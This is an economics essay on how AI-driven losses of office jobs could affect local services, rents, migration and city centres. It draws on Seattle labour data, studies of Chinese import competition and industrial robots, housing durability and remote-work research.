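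### How lost office jobs affect local services

Waiters, hairdressers and cleaners have little exposure to AI, but many of their customers work in offices. Economists use a local multiplier to measure how many other local jobs each new job supports. Moretti's estimate for factory jobs was 1.6. Clarridge (2026), in *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges*, cites an estimate of three for technology jobs in Washington state, from a study that an industry association commissioned. A higher number is plausible for technology because it pays so well. The average salary in the state's information sector, which includes much of the technology industry, was $290,455 in 2025, three times the state average.

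If office employers in a city cut 10,000 jobs, the two multipliers imply a loss of 16,000 or 30,000 other jobs. Both figures are probably too high, at least at first. Laid-off workers live on savings, severance pay and unemployment benefits for a while, and many find new work. The multiplier of three also counts jobs throughout the state, including those at companies that supply technology firms. In an expensive city, much of each paycheck goes to rent, so when a tenant loses a job and leaves, some of the loss falls on the landlord instead of local businesses.

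Service workers who lose their jobs also have less to spend on housing, which adds to the fall in rents. Those who keep their jobs could be better off, like the workers who stayed in city a in Moretti's model.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model how lost local spending could lead to more automation. The firms in their model are local businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm can keep a full team working with AI, or cut staff and let AI do more of the work. A full team does better work, so the firm spends a smaller share of its sales on AI, but the team's wages are a fixed cost. Workers spend part of their wages at other local firms, while payments for AI go to a company outside the region.

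In a simplified version, a full team costs $1 million a year, and cutting it in half saves $500,000. AI costs 5 cents per dollar of sales with a full team and 30 cents with half a team. Clients outside the city spend $1.65 million at each firm, and workers spend half of their wages at local firms. The firms' owners live elsewhere. Each firm has sales of $2.15 million ($1.65 million plus $500,000) if all firms keep their full teams, and $1.9 million if all of them cut their teams in half.

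| Profit of one firm | It keeps its team | It cuts its team in half |
|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep their teams | $1,042,500 | $1,005,000 |
| All other firms cut theirs in half | $805,000 | $830,000 |

Each firm does best by keeping its team if the others keep theirs, and by cutting if the others cut. Once they have all cut, no firm gains by rehiring alone, even though each would earn $212,500 more if they all rehired. Banerjee and Wang also show that when firms reorganize at different times, their expectations can determine the outcome. Firms that expect local sales to shrink cut staff, which makes sales shrink.

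In the example, the trap exists only if outside clients spend between $1.5 million and $1.75 million per firm. Above that range every firm keeps its team, and below it every firm cuts. Flexible wages narrow the range, because lower pay makes it cheaper to rehire. The model has no housing and no moves between cities, and Banerjee and Wang don't test it with real city data. The model seems to fit small local practices better than the banks and software companies that dominate expensive cities, because those companies sell mostly to customers elsewhere and lose little when local spending falls.

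### Jobs and rents in Seattle

Seattle has been losing technology jobs for almost four years. According to Clarridge, information jobs fell by 12.4 percent after December 2022 in King County, which includes Seattle and its suburb Bellevue, and by 8.3 percent statewide. Online job postings for computer and mathematical occupations fell by 44 percent between September 2022 and September 2026, while the number of people from those occupations in the state's unemployment insurance system rose from 900 to 3,747. Layoff notices covered 14,850 workers in the county in 2025, up 72 percent from 2024, according to the Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County's *Key insights from public labor market data* (2026).

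AI could explain some of this, since software developers are among the most exposed workers. A state study found that 30 percent of Seattle-area jobs are in AI-exposed occupations, the highest share of any region in the state, according to the Seattle Focal's *State report* (2026). But the decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, too early for employers to have replaced many people with it. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI could do the work. Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, mentions Meta and Microsoft as examples.

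Taxes may have moved some jobs from Seattle to Bellevue, in the same county. Seattle lost 18,000 jobs between 2024 and 2025, 70 percent of them downtown, while Bellevue gained about 5,300 (Cook 2026, *Downtown Seattle lost 13,000 jobs in a year*). Businesses blame a payroll tax that Seattle charges large employers. Even if all of Bellevue's new jobs came from Seattle, they would account for less than a third of Seattle's loss.

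The rest of the local economy has held up better than the multipliers would predict. The Washington Employment Security Department's *King County profile* (2026) shows 1,600 fewer information jobs in September 2026 than a year earlier, and 2,900 fewer in professional and business services. With a multiplier of three, those 4,500 lost jobs would lead to the loss of another 13,500. Instead, total employment rose by 1,800, with 2,100 more jobs in hotels, restaurants and entertainment. Health care and education added 5,300 jobs, which may have offset some losses elsewhere. The county's unemployment rate was 4.8 percent, the same as a year before.

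In October, Microsoft, which is based near Seattle, offered buyouts to about 60,000 workers, a quarter of its staff, according to KLCC's *How the AI race is impacting Seattle's economy* (2026). The September job figures include none of the departures, so later figures will be a larger test, although many of those workers live elsewhere and not all will accept.

Home sales in Seattle have weakened more clearly than rents. In *Tech layoffs hit Seattle housing market as pending sales post sharpest drop*, Schlosser (2026) reports from Redfin data that 15.6 percent fewer homes went under contract in July 2026 than a year earlier, the largest fall among major American metro areas. Buyers faced high prices as well as the fear of losing their jobs. Zumper's measure of one-bedroom rent in Seattle still rose 3.7 percent in the year to April. It makes sense that sales react before rents, because a buyer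 has to be confident about many years of income, while a tenant only has to be confident about the next year.

### Washington, New York and London

Washington, D.C., lost about 34,000 jobs, or 4.5 percent, between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *County Employment and Wages in Washington* (2026). That was the largest percentage loss in the country. Digital Planet ranks the city as the most vulnerable to AI, but the main cause of the losses was almost certainly the federal government's heavy workforce cuts in 2025. Neighboring Maryland, where many federal employees live and work, lost 1.7 percent of its jobs.

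In New York state, employment fell by 0.3 percent over the same year, but the average weekly wage rose by 6.5 percent, more than in any other state. This may mostly reflect a good year for finance, since early 2026 includes Wall Street's bonus season. Such a fast rise would be surprising if AI had already replaced many highly paid office workers, though layoffs of lower-paid clerks could also raise the average. In New York City, Zumper's one-bedroom rent fell by 2.2 percent in the year to April 2026, but this modest decline could have many causes besides AI.

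London's job market was also weak. In April, *London's Economy Today*, the city government's monthly bulletin, reported that it "retains weak underlying momentum" (Ahmed, Douglass and Zhang, 2026). Dwan-O'Reilly found early signs that employers were hiring fewer people for some of the most exposed administrative and professional jobs. But hiring had slowed in general, and few employers had reported cutting staff because of AI. Layoff counts would miss slower hiring, which affects young people most. The Seattle Focal mentions early American research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other occupations after ChatGPT's release.

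### Are exposed cities more resilient?

The property services firm JLL says the cities most exposed to AI have shown the most resilience. Its research found that the American markets with the most jobs at risk from AI also have the strongest demand for space from AI companies, according to its press release *AI driving deep divergence across real estate markets* (Olp, 2026). The main example is San Francisco, where AI companies have signed nearly 30 percent of office leases since 2025.

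This evidence is about offices, and JLL earns money from office leasing. Employment is a better test of whether workers in exposed places are doing well. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the six places that Digital Planet considers most vulnerable, the three states where it expects the smallest share of jobs to disappear, and California.

| March 2025 to March 2026 | Jobs | Average weekly wage |
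|---|---|---|
| **Most vulnerable** | | |
| Washington, D.C. | −4.5% | +4.5% |
| Massachusetts | −0.9% | +4.8% |
| Virginia | −0.2% | +4.0% |
| Maryland | −1.7% | +2.7% |
| Washington state | −0.2% | +2.7% |
| Colorado | −0.7% | +5.4% |
| **Least vulnerable** | | |
| Wyoming | −0.1% | +5.8% |
| Mississippi | −0.2% | +3.3% |
| Louisiana | −0.5% | +4.0% |
| **Other** | | |
| California | +0.9% | +2.7% |
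| United States | +0.1% | +3.9% |

Jobs fell in all six of the most vulnerable places while they grew slightly nationwide, so these places do not look resilient. Federal cuts can explain the losses in Washington, D.C., and Maryland, but probably not those in Massachusetts or Colorado. But the evidence that AI caused the losses is weak, because Virginia and Washington state did no worse than Mississippi and Louisiana. Wages rose faster than the national average in four of the six places.

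California supports JLL's view to some extent, because employment there grew even though Digital Planet ranks San Jose as the most vulnerable metro area. But most of the exposed cities don't have a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. JLL also expects demand for offices to shrink in places where AI automates back-office work. It attributes the record rents for the best offices partly to a lack of new construction, which has nothing to do with how well a city's workers adapt.

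## Where do displaced workers go?

In the standard theory, when people lose office jobs in an expensive city, some leave, rents fall, and the rest stay because the city has become cheaper. But when Chinese competition closed American factories after 2001, workers in the affected places became less likely to take jobs elsewhere. Office workers in expensive cities may be more likely to move, though there is still little direct evidence on where those laid off in 2025 and 2026 have gone.

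### The prediction

Suppose pay in City A, the richer of the two example cities, falls by $10,000 a year. If people can move freely, enough leave that yearly rent also falls by $10,000, and landowners bear the whole loss. *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (Notowidigdo, 2020) adds moving costs to this kind of model. If leaving costs the marginal worker the equivalent of $4,000 a year, people stop leaving once yearly rent has fallen by $6,000, so renters lose $4,000 a year and landowners lose $6,000.

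How many people leave a city when pay falls depends on how long its homes last. If owners tore down every home that lost its tenant, rents would barely fall and people would keep leaving. Since homes stand for decades, a small number of departures is enough to bring rents down. The theory therefore predicts lower rents in a city where pay falls, but not necessarily a large loss of residents.

Cheaper rent can make up for a pay cut more easily than for a layoff. Someone who has lost a $120,000 salary gains little from lower rent unless they find another job in the same city, so displaced workers are likely to be the first to leave.

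### Factory towns after 2001

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, tested this using the jump in Chinese imports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They followed workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019 through employers' payroll records, and compared commuting zones whose industries faced more or less competition from Chinese goods. They used China's exports to eight other rich countries as an instrument, because those exports should not depend on changes in what Americans wanted to buy.

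The table shows how a commuting zone with exposure one standard deviation above average differed from an average one by 2019. All figures are percentage points of the working-age population in 2000.

| | Difference by 2019 |
|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +3.5 |
| Workers who left for jobs in other zones | −0.29 |
| Workers who arrived from jobs in other zones | −0.58 |
| Workers who stopped working | +0.42 |
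| Adults who started their first recorded job | +1.04 |

The loss of factory jobs equals about one factory worker in seven. Exposed places attracted fewer workers, as the theory predicts, but they also lost fewer workers to other places, which the theory does not predict. These results are relative to less exposed places, so many people still moved away, but fewer than would have without the imports. The records also show where people work, not where they live, so a laid-off worker who moved to another state and retired is counted as having stopped working rather than moved.

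Employment in the exposed places began to recover after 2010. By 2019 they had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it, but former factory workers took few of them. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that workers who switched from factories to other sectors account for 14 percent of the decline in factory jobs. Most of the new workers had been under 18 in 2000 or were immigrants in their first American job. They worked in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, and 62 percent of the net growth was in jobs that paid no more than the lowest-paid third of American workers had earned in 2000. Because the population grew too, the share of adults with a job was still about 1 percentage point lower than in less exposed places.

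Among people who had worked in the factories in 2000, the best-paid third had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere in employment by 2019. The other two thirds were less likely to have moved up into well-paid work. In an earlier version of the study, Autor and colleagues conclude that the original workers as a group did not fully recover their earnings. Bartik (2018), using linked individual census records, also found that competition with China lowered the earnings of workers who were already there. If people could move without difficulty or expense, workers would have relocated until those in the exposed places earned as much as similar workers elsewhere.

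A city's employment can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not. If AI eliminates office jobs in Seattle and total employment there is back to normal ten years later, the laid-off workers may still be doing badly.

### Robots and missing newcomers

Industrial robots, such as the welding arms in car plants, also eliminated factory jobs during these years. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) compared their effects with those of Chinese imports across 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered population growth by 0.78 percentage points a decade, when the average zone grew by 9.3 percent, and lowered house prices by 3.5 percent. Chinese imports had no clear effect on either population growth or house prices.

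Robots slowed population growth because fewer people moved in, not because more people left. A drop in arrivals alone can shrink a city. If 50,000 people move in and 50,000 move out each year, and arrivals then fall to 40,000, the city loses 10,000 residents a year. Asking rents can also fall quickly, because newcomers make up a large share of the people looking for a home.

Faber and colleagues attribute the difference between the two shocks to their effects on jobs outside manufacturing. Chinese competition did not reduce those jobs, possibly because cheaper parts from China let companies expand their design, sales and management work. Robots reduced jobs in shops, construction and business services as well as in factories. Many of the lost service jobs would have gone to educated people from other places, who then did not come. For every 1 percent fall in a group's employment, its population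 fell by 0.60 percent among people with at least some college education and by 0.27 percent among people without any.

The two studies disagree about whether Chinese imports reduced arrivals. They cover different years, and Faber and colleagues count address changes on tax returns instead of job changes. But neither finds that job losses led to more departures.

AI may affect places more as robots did than as imports did, because the jobs most exposed to it bring educated newcomers to expensive cities. Faber and colleagues suggest that if educated workers move readily, its effect could differ from that of both robots and imports. The first sign might be fewer young graduates moving to San Francisco or New York, rather than laid-off employees leaving.

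### Homes last longer than jobs

Glaeser and Gyourko's *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (2005) explains why declining cities shrink so slowly. Because the homes remain, as in Detroit, decline lowers house prices more than it reduces the population, whereas growth mostly adds residents.

They checked this in 321 American cities from 1970 to 2000. In cities that lost residents, real house prices fell 1.8 percent for each 1 percent of population lost in a decade. In growing cities, prices rose only 0.23 percent for each 1 percent gained. These are correlations, because jobs affect both prices and population. Population decline also often lasted for decades. Of the 39 large cities that lost residents in the 1950s, 37 also lost residents in the 1970s and 23 in the 1990s.

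Cheap homes then change who lives in a city. Glaeser and Gyourko argue that skilled workers leave when pay falls. They also argue that cheap housing attracts people with weaker ties to the job market, who care less about local wages. This helps explain why shrinking cities tend to be poor.

The most expensive cities would probably not decay at first as Detroit and Buffalo did. In those two cities, many homes already sold for less than they would have cost to build, so further job losses led to decay. In City A, housing rent is $54,000 a year and the building costs $20,000 a year, so rent could fall by more than half and still cover the cost of a new building. Long before rent fell that far, teachers, cooks and others who could not afford the city would begin to move in. An expensive city could therefore lose a large part of its office jobs and still have few empty homes, with landowners bearing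 most of the loss. Glaeser and Gyourko treat coastal California as an exception to their pattern for a related reason, which is that demand there has raised prices much more than population.

Replacing one group of residents with another takes time, though, so some homes could stand empty for a while.

### Who is compensated for staying

If pay in a city falls by 10 percent and rents fall by 15 percent, the lower rents make up for more of what low-paid workers lose, because they spend a larger share of their income on housing.

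| | Cook | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Rent before | $20,000 | $32,000 |
| Pay lost | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Rent saved | $3,000 | $4,800 |
| Net loss as a share of pay | 2.5% | 7% |

Public benefits such as food stamps also rise when local jobs disappear, and they go mainly to people with low incomes. Using data on 215 metro areas from 1980 to 2000, Notowidigdo estimated that these benefits explain most of why workers without a college degree leave declining cities less readily than graduates do. Cheaper housing explains less of the difference. The estimated cost of moving is modest and about the same for both groups. On this view, low-paid workers stay mostly because they have less to gain from leaving, and much of the cost of the lost jobs falls on homeowners, landlords and taxpayers.

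The same data fit the idea that homes last. When national trends favored a city's industries, each extra 1 percent of predicted job growth raised its population by almost 4 percent. When trends went against those industries, each further 1 percent of predicted job loss had no measurable effect on population, although rents and wages fell.

Notowidigdo's estimate of moving costs is probably too low, because it assumes that a city is as pleasant after losing jobs as before. Autor and colleagues cite research in which import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services and increased crime. If people stayed even though their city was getting worse, more than cheap rent must have kept them there. Autor and colleagues suggest that displaced factory workers may have stayed because of family, friends or a lack of money, because benefits and lower living costs made staying bearable, or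 because the places they could have moved to were also losing jobs. They cannot tell from their data which reason mattered most.

### When owners cannot sell

Notowidigdo's model assumes that everyone rents. Homeowners can lose their savings as well as their jobs, and losing the savings can make it hard to leave. Suppose two neighbors own identical houses worth $1.5 million. One bought recently and owes $1.2 million; the other bought long ago and owes $200,000. If prices fall by 25 percent, each house sells for $1.125 million. The long-time owner has $925,000 left after repaying the loan. The recent buyer has lost the $300,000 down payment and would need another $75,000 to repay the bank.

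Mortgage rates can also keep people in place. A borrower who owes $1 million at a fixed 3 percent pays about $30,000 a year in interest. Buying elsewhere with a new loan of the same size at 6 percent would double that, so moving to a cheaper city saves money only if the new home costs much less.

### High rents in the places with better jobs

Before 1980, Americans moved on balance from poor states to rich ones. In Ganong and Shoag's (2016) model, workers who move to a rich place push down wages there, which narrows the gap with poorer places. Workers of all skill levels make this move when building is easy. In a later version, *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, Ganong and Shoag (2017) report that both this migration and the narrowing of the gap have declined dramatically over about thirty years. Over the same period, house prices rose more in rich places, and less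 skilled workers began to go elsewhere.

In the two example cities, a standard home costs $30,000 more a year in City A than in City B. After paying for housing, a lawyer who would earn $130,000 in City A and $80,000 in City B gains $20,000 a year by moving to City A. A cleaner who would earn $36,000 instead of $28,000 loses $22,000, or $7,000 in a home with half the extra rent. According to Harvard Magazine's *High housing costs restrict labor mobility, threatening economic growth* (2012), Shoag found that the rise in house prices that goes with a given rise in income doubled after 1980. A research summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a country where some places attract college graduates while others mostly keep or receive workers without degrees.

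Ganong and Shoag put much of the blame on housing regulation, though Louie and colleagues have questioned how well regulation predicts prices. But high rents keep cleaners out whatever their cause.

If AI replaces call center staff in a city with low rents, San Francisco's boom is of little use to them, because the jobs they could get there would not pay enough to cover the rent. High rents make it easy for an office worker displaced in San Francisco to leave, but expensive to return. Someone who gives up an old lease at $3,000 a month would have to pay more than $4,000 to come back, so they have a reason to stay and see whether another job turns up.

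### Are office workers different?

Some of the evidence suggests that office workers would leave more readily than factory workers did. In places exposed to Chinese imports, workers in the lowest-paid third of jobs became less likely to take work elsewhere, while the best-paid third of jobs lost workers to other areas. Faber and colleagues' figures for educated workers also support this. If Notowidigdo is right about benefits, an engineer has more reason to leave than a cook because benefits replace very little of a $160,000 salary.

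Many office workers also own homes that are worth far more than similar ones elsewhere. An owner who sells for $1.5 million, repays a $500,000 mortgage and buys a $400,000 house in a cheaper city has $600,000 left. That may be enough to retire early or take a lower-paid job, an option that owners lack in factory towns where homes were never worth much. If the price of the first home falls 25 percent before the sale, the owner has only $225,000 left. Owners who fear for their jobs therefore have a reason to sell before prices drop, and if many do so at once, they cause the drop.

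Office workers may have other reasons not to move. The third reason Autor and colleagues suggest could be stronger with AI than it was with imports. Chinese competition hit only some towns, while a model that can do an accountant's work in San Francisco can do it in Denver on the same day. If employers need fewer accountants everywhere, moving doesn't help much. Large cities also offer more chances to find another job in the same field. KQED describes a biochemist who spent more than two decades in Northern California working for three companies, in South San Francisco, Davis and Emeryville.

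### Moves by technology workers

The available data for 2025 and 2026 mostly count jobs or describe moves in general, and do not track people after a layoff. *Gen Z fled San Francisco for Texas and Florida* (Lake, 2026) reports that young workers have spent several years leaving the city for cheaper places with a better work-life balance, and names Nashville and Orlando as new destinations. The moves began during the pandemic, before AI could have replaced many people, and Lake does not say how many of those who left had lost a job.

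New technology jobs are still concentrated in expensive places. The property firm CBRE counted 394,300 technology workers in New York in 2025, 30,640 (about 8 percent) more than in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Fuhgeddaboudit*. That put New York ahead of the Bay Area for the first time. The Bay Area still leads in AI jobs, with 98,699 workers to New York's 67,949, according to The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco for the first*. Together, the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington have 37 percent of the country's AI specialists, and AI roles made up 31 percent of open American technology jobs in June 2026. A laid-off programmer who retrains for AI therefore has good reason to stay in an expensive city or move to one. Those who leave the field have more freedom to choose somewhere cheap. The CBRE figures don't show how many people have done either, because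 new graduates may account for most of the growth.

Some technology workers move only a short distance. A Meta engineer who lives in San Mateo County told Fortune that he could not save for retirement if he paid $4,000 a month in rent. Moves like this shift demand out of the city but not out of the metro area, so metro-wide migration figures matter most for rents.

Layoff announcements are a poor guide to where displaced workers live. Weinberg's *Where Are Most Tech Layoffs?* examined filings from an earlier wave of cuts at 20 Bay Area technology companies, including Uber, Lyft and Airbnb. Three quarters of the people laid off worked outside the region, typically in satellite offices.

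### Rents in the cities that receive them

Suppose 20,000 households leave expensive cities for a cheaper metro area with 800,000 homes. If they want the same housing as local households, demand there rises by 2.5 percent. Households with savings from a San Francisco home may want more space, so the table also shows the result if each takes twice as much housing as a local household. The table uses the earlier formula with a demand elasticity of 0.7.

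| Rise in rents | Same housing as locals | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| First year, before anyone can build | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Long run, supply elasticity 0.5 | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Long run, supply elasticity 3 | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Local renters are worse off in every row unless the newcomers also raise local pay. Newcomers with savings or a remote job create work for local people by spending money in shops and restaurants. Those without a job compete for local office work, which can hold down pay. Newcomers who arrive with cash from selling a home are more likely to push up house prices than rents, at least at first.

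The effect on the cities they leave is larger. If the same 20,000 households left a metro area with 800,000 homes, rents would fall by 3.6 percent and stay lower because the homes remain. This is consistent with Glaeser and Gyourko's estimates of 1.8 percent for shrinking cities and 0.23 percent for growing ones. Tenants across the country would gain on balance, while owners in the expensive city would lose more than owners in the cheap one gain.

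Recent rents also suggest that cities that have been building housing can absorb many newcomers. In Austin, Miami and Phoenix, rents barely rose in the year to September 2026, even though Zillow's rental demand index jumped. The index measures interest in rentals, not arrivals, so it may overstate how many people came. Rents could also rise faster once the new apartments are full.

Given Weinberg's finding about satellite offices, a cheaper city may gain tenants from San Francisco while losing jobs at the same companies' branch offices. If the city depends on those offices, its rents could fall even as newcomers arrive.

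## Will people still pay to live near their work?

Workers who keep their jobs can also push rents down if they no longer want to live near the office. As remote work spread between 2020 and 2024, homes 20 kilometers from the center of the largest American metro areas gained about a quarter in value relative to homes 2 kilometers out. AI could further weaken the reasons to live near work, because it can answer questions that people used to take to colleagues. But the companies that build AI are crowding into a few neighborhoods of San Francisco.

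### Four reasons to pay for a central home

Living near work saves travel time. Suppose a worker at the edge of a city spends an hour a day more commuting than one who lives near the office. At $30 an hour and 230 working days a year, that time is worth $6,900, so the central home can rent for $6,900 a year more. If people commute two days a week instead of five, the difference falls to $2,760, and the owner of the central home loses $4,140 a year in rent even if nobody loses a job. AI affects this saving by making it easier to work from home and by driving cars.

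Two more reasons to live near work are better matching between workers and firms and the spread of knowledge, which *The Dynamics of Cities* (Heblich, 2026) lists among the sources of agglomeration. AI can replace the spread of knowledge most directly, at least when a worker needs to learn something that others already know. Matching is harder to replace, because AI doesn't put more employers within reach of a worker's home. If AI makes jobs less secure, living near many possible employers could even be worth more, though software that finds and tests candidates anywhere would reduce that advantage.

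People also pay to live near restaurants, culture and company. AI can't replace dinner with friends, and if it makes people richer they will have more to spend on evenings out. But the economist Tyler Cowen writes in *How will AI affect cities and travel?* that AI makes him want either to stay at home or to go somewhere very distant. A 35-minute drive into Washington appeals to him less than it used to, though he calls himself an outlier.

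### What remote work did to homes

In *Flattening the Curve*, Gupta, Mittal and colleagues (2021) measured how rents and prices change with distance from city hall in the 30 largest American metro areas, after adjusting for residents' income, age and race. The table converts their estimates into the discount on a home 50 kilometers out compared with one at the center.

| Discount 50 km from the center | December 2019 | December 2020 |
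|---|---|---|
| Rent | 12% | 0% |
| House price | 33% | 30% |

Prices moved less than rents because buyers in 2020 expected the center to recover. Gupta and colleagues combined the price and rent changes with a survey in which 36 percent of property professionals thought the change in working habits was permanent. On that basis they expected central rents to grow 3.5 percentage points faster than suburban ones in 2021, with a smaller lead in later years.

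In the largest metro areas, central homes had not regained their lost price premium by the end of 2024. *Remote Work and City Structure* (Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg, 2025) tracks house prices in the 25 metro areas with more than 1.5 million jobs. A home 20 kilometers from the center had gained about 2 percent relative to one 2 kilometers out by January 2021, and about 24 percent by the end of 2024. In metro areas with fewer than 150,000 jobs, the gap returned to about its old size. San Francisco's rents have since risen much faster in the city than around it, so the premium for a central home can recover.

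Remote work also raised the price of housing as a whole. Mondragon and Wieland (2022), in *Housing Demand and Remote Work*, found that places where more people worked from home before the pandemic had faster price growth once it began, but not earlier. They used this pre-pandemic share as an instrument for remote work in 2023. Each extra percentage point of remote work raised real house prices by 1.72 percent. Part of that effect came from people moving between cities, which raises prices in one place and lowers them in another. With migration held fixed, the effect was 0.92 percent. The Census Bureau counted 12.9 percent of workers as remote in 2023. Multiplying 12.9 by 0.92 gives a price increase of 11.9 percent, well over half of the 18.9 percent rise in real house prices between December 2019 and December 2023.

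The estimated effect of remote work changed little after controlling for low interest rates, stimulus payments and a taste for open space, which could have produced a similar pattern. It also did not change after those influences had largely faded by mid-2022. The effect on rents is less certain. In the metro areas that Zillow's rent index covers, an extra percentage point of remote work raised rents by 0.37 percent and house prices by 1.29 percent. In the smaller set of places that CoreLogic's index covers, it raised rents by 0.87 percent and house prices by 1.16 percent.

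People who work at home want more room, and large houses gained 40 percent more from remote work than small ones did. So landowners as a group did not lose when people stopped commuting, though those near the offices lost relative to those farther out. If AI makes remote work easier for people who keep their salaries, the same could happen again.

### What it did to offices

Offices had no such compensation. Nationwide, yearly revenue from office leases fell by more than 15 percent between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, according to Columbia Business School. Because leases run for years, much of the loss arrives only when they expire. *Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* (Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) therefore estimates what the buildings will earn in the long run, and puts the loss in value at 46 percent for New York City's offices and $556.8 billion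 nationwide. The best buildings lost less, because firms that needed less space moved to nicer offices.

Lower office values reduce property tax revenue, so a city has to cut services or raise taxes, which makes its center less attractive. Van Nieuwerburgh still considers this "urban doom loop" a risk for cities that depend on commercial property taxes. He also sees downtowns shifting toward housing and entertainment as owners convert or demolish old offices.

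A firm that replaces staff with AI needs fewer desks, as does a firm whose staff work from home. But the effects on housing differ, because remote workers kept their pay and spent some of it on bigger homes, which laid-off workers cannot do. Remote work is therefore a better guide to how AI could affect offices than to how it could affect house prices.

### Busy centers and empty ones

The pandemic sent office workers home almost everywhere, but only some city centers filled up again. Monte and colleagues explain this as a coordination problem. Going downtown is worth more to each worker when others are there, but workers don't take into account how much their own presence helps the rest.

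In a simplified version with two cities, a fifth of each city's office workers always go in, because they like it or have no space at home. Another fifth never do, and the rest choose whatever pays better. In the big city, each additional 1 percent of office workers who are downtown raises a worker's gain from going in by $200 a year, and commuting costs $10,000 a year. In the small city, the figures are $100 and $1,500.

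| Net gain from going in | Big city | Small city |
|---|---|---|
| When 80% of workers are downtown | +$6,000 | +$6,500 |
| When 20% are downtown | −$6,000 | +$500 |

Before the pandemic, both centers are busy and every flexible worker has a reason to come in. When the lockdown ends, the fifth of workers who always go in return first. That is enough to bring back the flexible workers in the small city but not in the big one, where the center stays at 20 percent even though the flexible workers would each be $6,000 better off if they all came back.

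Mobile phone location data fit this account. By July 2022, trips to the center had leveled off at about 60 percent of their earlier number in the largest metro areas, and at about 40 percent in New York and San Francisco. In the smallest metro areas they had fully recovered. Jobs that people can do from home make up 43 percent of employment in metro areas where trips stayed at least 40 percent down, and 34 percent where they fully recovered. That difference seems too small to support the simpler explanation that big cities just have more of these jobs. Pay for remote work, relative to office work, also barely changed between 2018 and 2022, which makes a sudden improvement in remote-work technology unlikely.

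Monte and colleagues estimate that a permanently quieter center lowers residents' welfare by 2.3 percent on average, and by 2.8 percent in San Francisco. The loss is modest because people commute less. The estimate depends on how much workers learn from one another, which is hard to measure.

In the example, AI could weaken the center for a long time before attendance fell. Suppose AI supplies some of what workers used to get from people downtown, and the $200 falls to $150. With 80 percent of workers there, going in is still worth $12,000 and costs $10,000, so nobody changes their habits. If it falls to $120, going in is worth only $9,600, and the flexible workers start to leave. Each departure makes going in less valuable for those who remain, until only 20 percent of workers are left in the center. Steady attendance is therefore weak evidence that a center is safe from this kind of decline.

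### Does AI replace colleagues?

Michael Goff, who writes a running review of research on cities, argues that AI will disperse them because it supplies knowledge without a human expert. The telephone and the internet let people reach distant experts, but an expert still had to respond. His best evidence is a study of about 5,000 customer support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. An AI assistant raised the agents' productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, while experienced agents gained almost nothing. The assistant seemed to pass on the best agents' methods, which novices would otherwise learn by sitting near those agents.

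That matters for rents because young workers gain the most from big cities. If they can learn their jobs from software, or if firms hire fewer of them, they lose one of the main reasons to pay high rents. Goff suggests checking whether the extra pay that young workers earn in large cities is smaller in industries more exposed to AI. He knows of nobody who has done this.

Output per person tends to grow with a city's population raised to a small power, usually between 0.05 and 0.10. He expects that power to fall by at least 0.01 between 2025 and 2035. If it fell from 0.08 to 0.07, a city ten times as large as another would go from 20 percent richer per person to 17.5 percent richer. If pay followed output and workers moved freely, the gap in yearly rents would shrink by about an eighth, so even this forecast of dispersal would leave most of the premium on big-city land in place.

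Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in an interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), that AI would for some time strengthen cities with a specialty, such as high-frequency trading in Chicago or certain kinds of finance in New York, where professionals gather "in dense quantities to swap ideas." He also pointed out that Anthropic sends people to sell its AI, even though the AI could probably write the sales pitch, because customers want to deal with people.

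Goff and Clark disagree less than it seems. Goff cites research on 20 million articles and 4 million patent applications in which remote teams were consistently less likely to make breakthroughs than teams that worked in one place. He accepts that people who combine ideas into new ones may go on clustering. He and Clark disagree over how many jobs are like that. A trader may learn something over lunch that AI can't yet supply, while much of what a junior accountant learns from a manager is already in books. Evidence from remote work gives Clark some support. City Journal describes research by Liu and Su, which found that the extra pay in big cities shrank for jobs that went remote, especially the extra pay for relationship-building skills. Those skills seem to have been worth more when people met in person. Remote hiring also exposed big-city workers to more competition, which could account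 for part of the fall.

Forecasts that technology would empty cities have a poor record. The management writer Peter Drucker declared in 1989 that "commuting to office work is obsolete" (quoted in Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh's 2023 slides on their office study), but the opposite happened for the next 30 years. Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh (2025), in *Urban-Biased Growth*, found that American wages have grown faster in denser places since 1980, and that all of the extra growth came from large business services firms that used a lot of information technology. They attribute this to cheaper computing, which helps large firms more. AI could do the same, but it could also let a team of five do the work of a department, and a small team has less need for a big city's labor market.

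In an early hint from Beijing, educated workers kept coming to the neighborhoods most exposed to AI even as advertised wages fell. From this, He and colleagues conclude that AI increases the benefits of proximity. But they have no data on why the workers came, and people may have kept moving to the business districts out of habit. Workers who come for lower pay also can't bid as much for homes.

### Where AI companies hire and rent

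The people who build AI can use it earlier and more heavily than anyone else, and so far they have not dispersed. The Bay Area had 13 percent of American AI-related job postings, according to Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025). CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) reports that the region added more than 20,000 AI jobs in the year to mid-2026, while its total technology workforce was 6 percent smaller than in 2022. AI roles made up 57 percent of the region's technology job postings, up from 20 percent in 2022.

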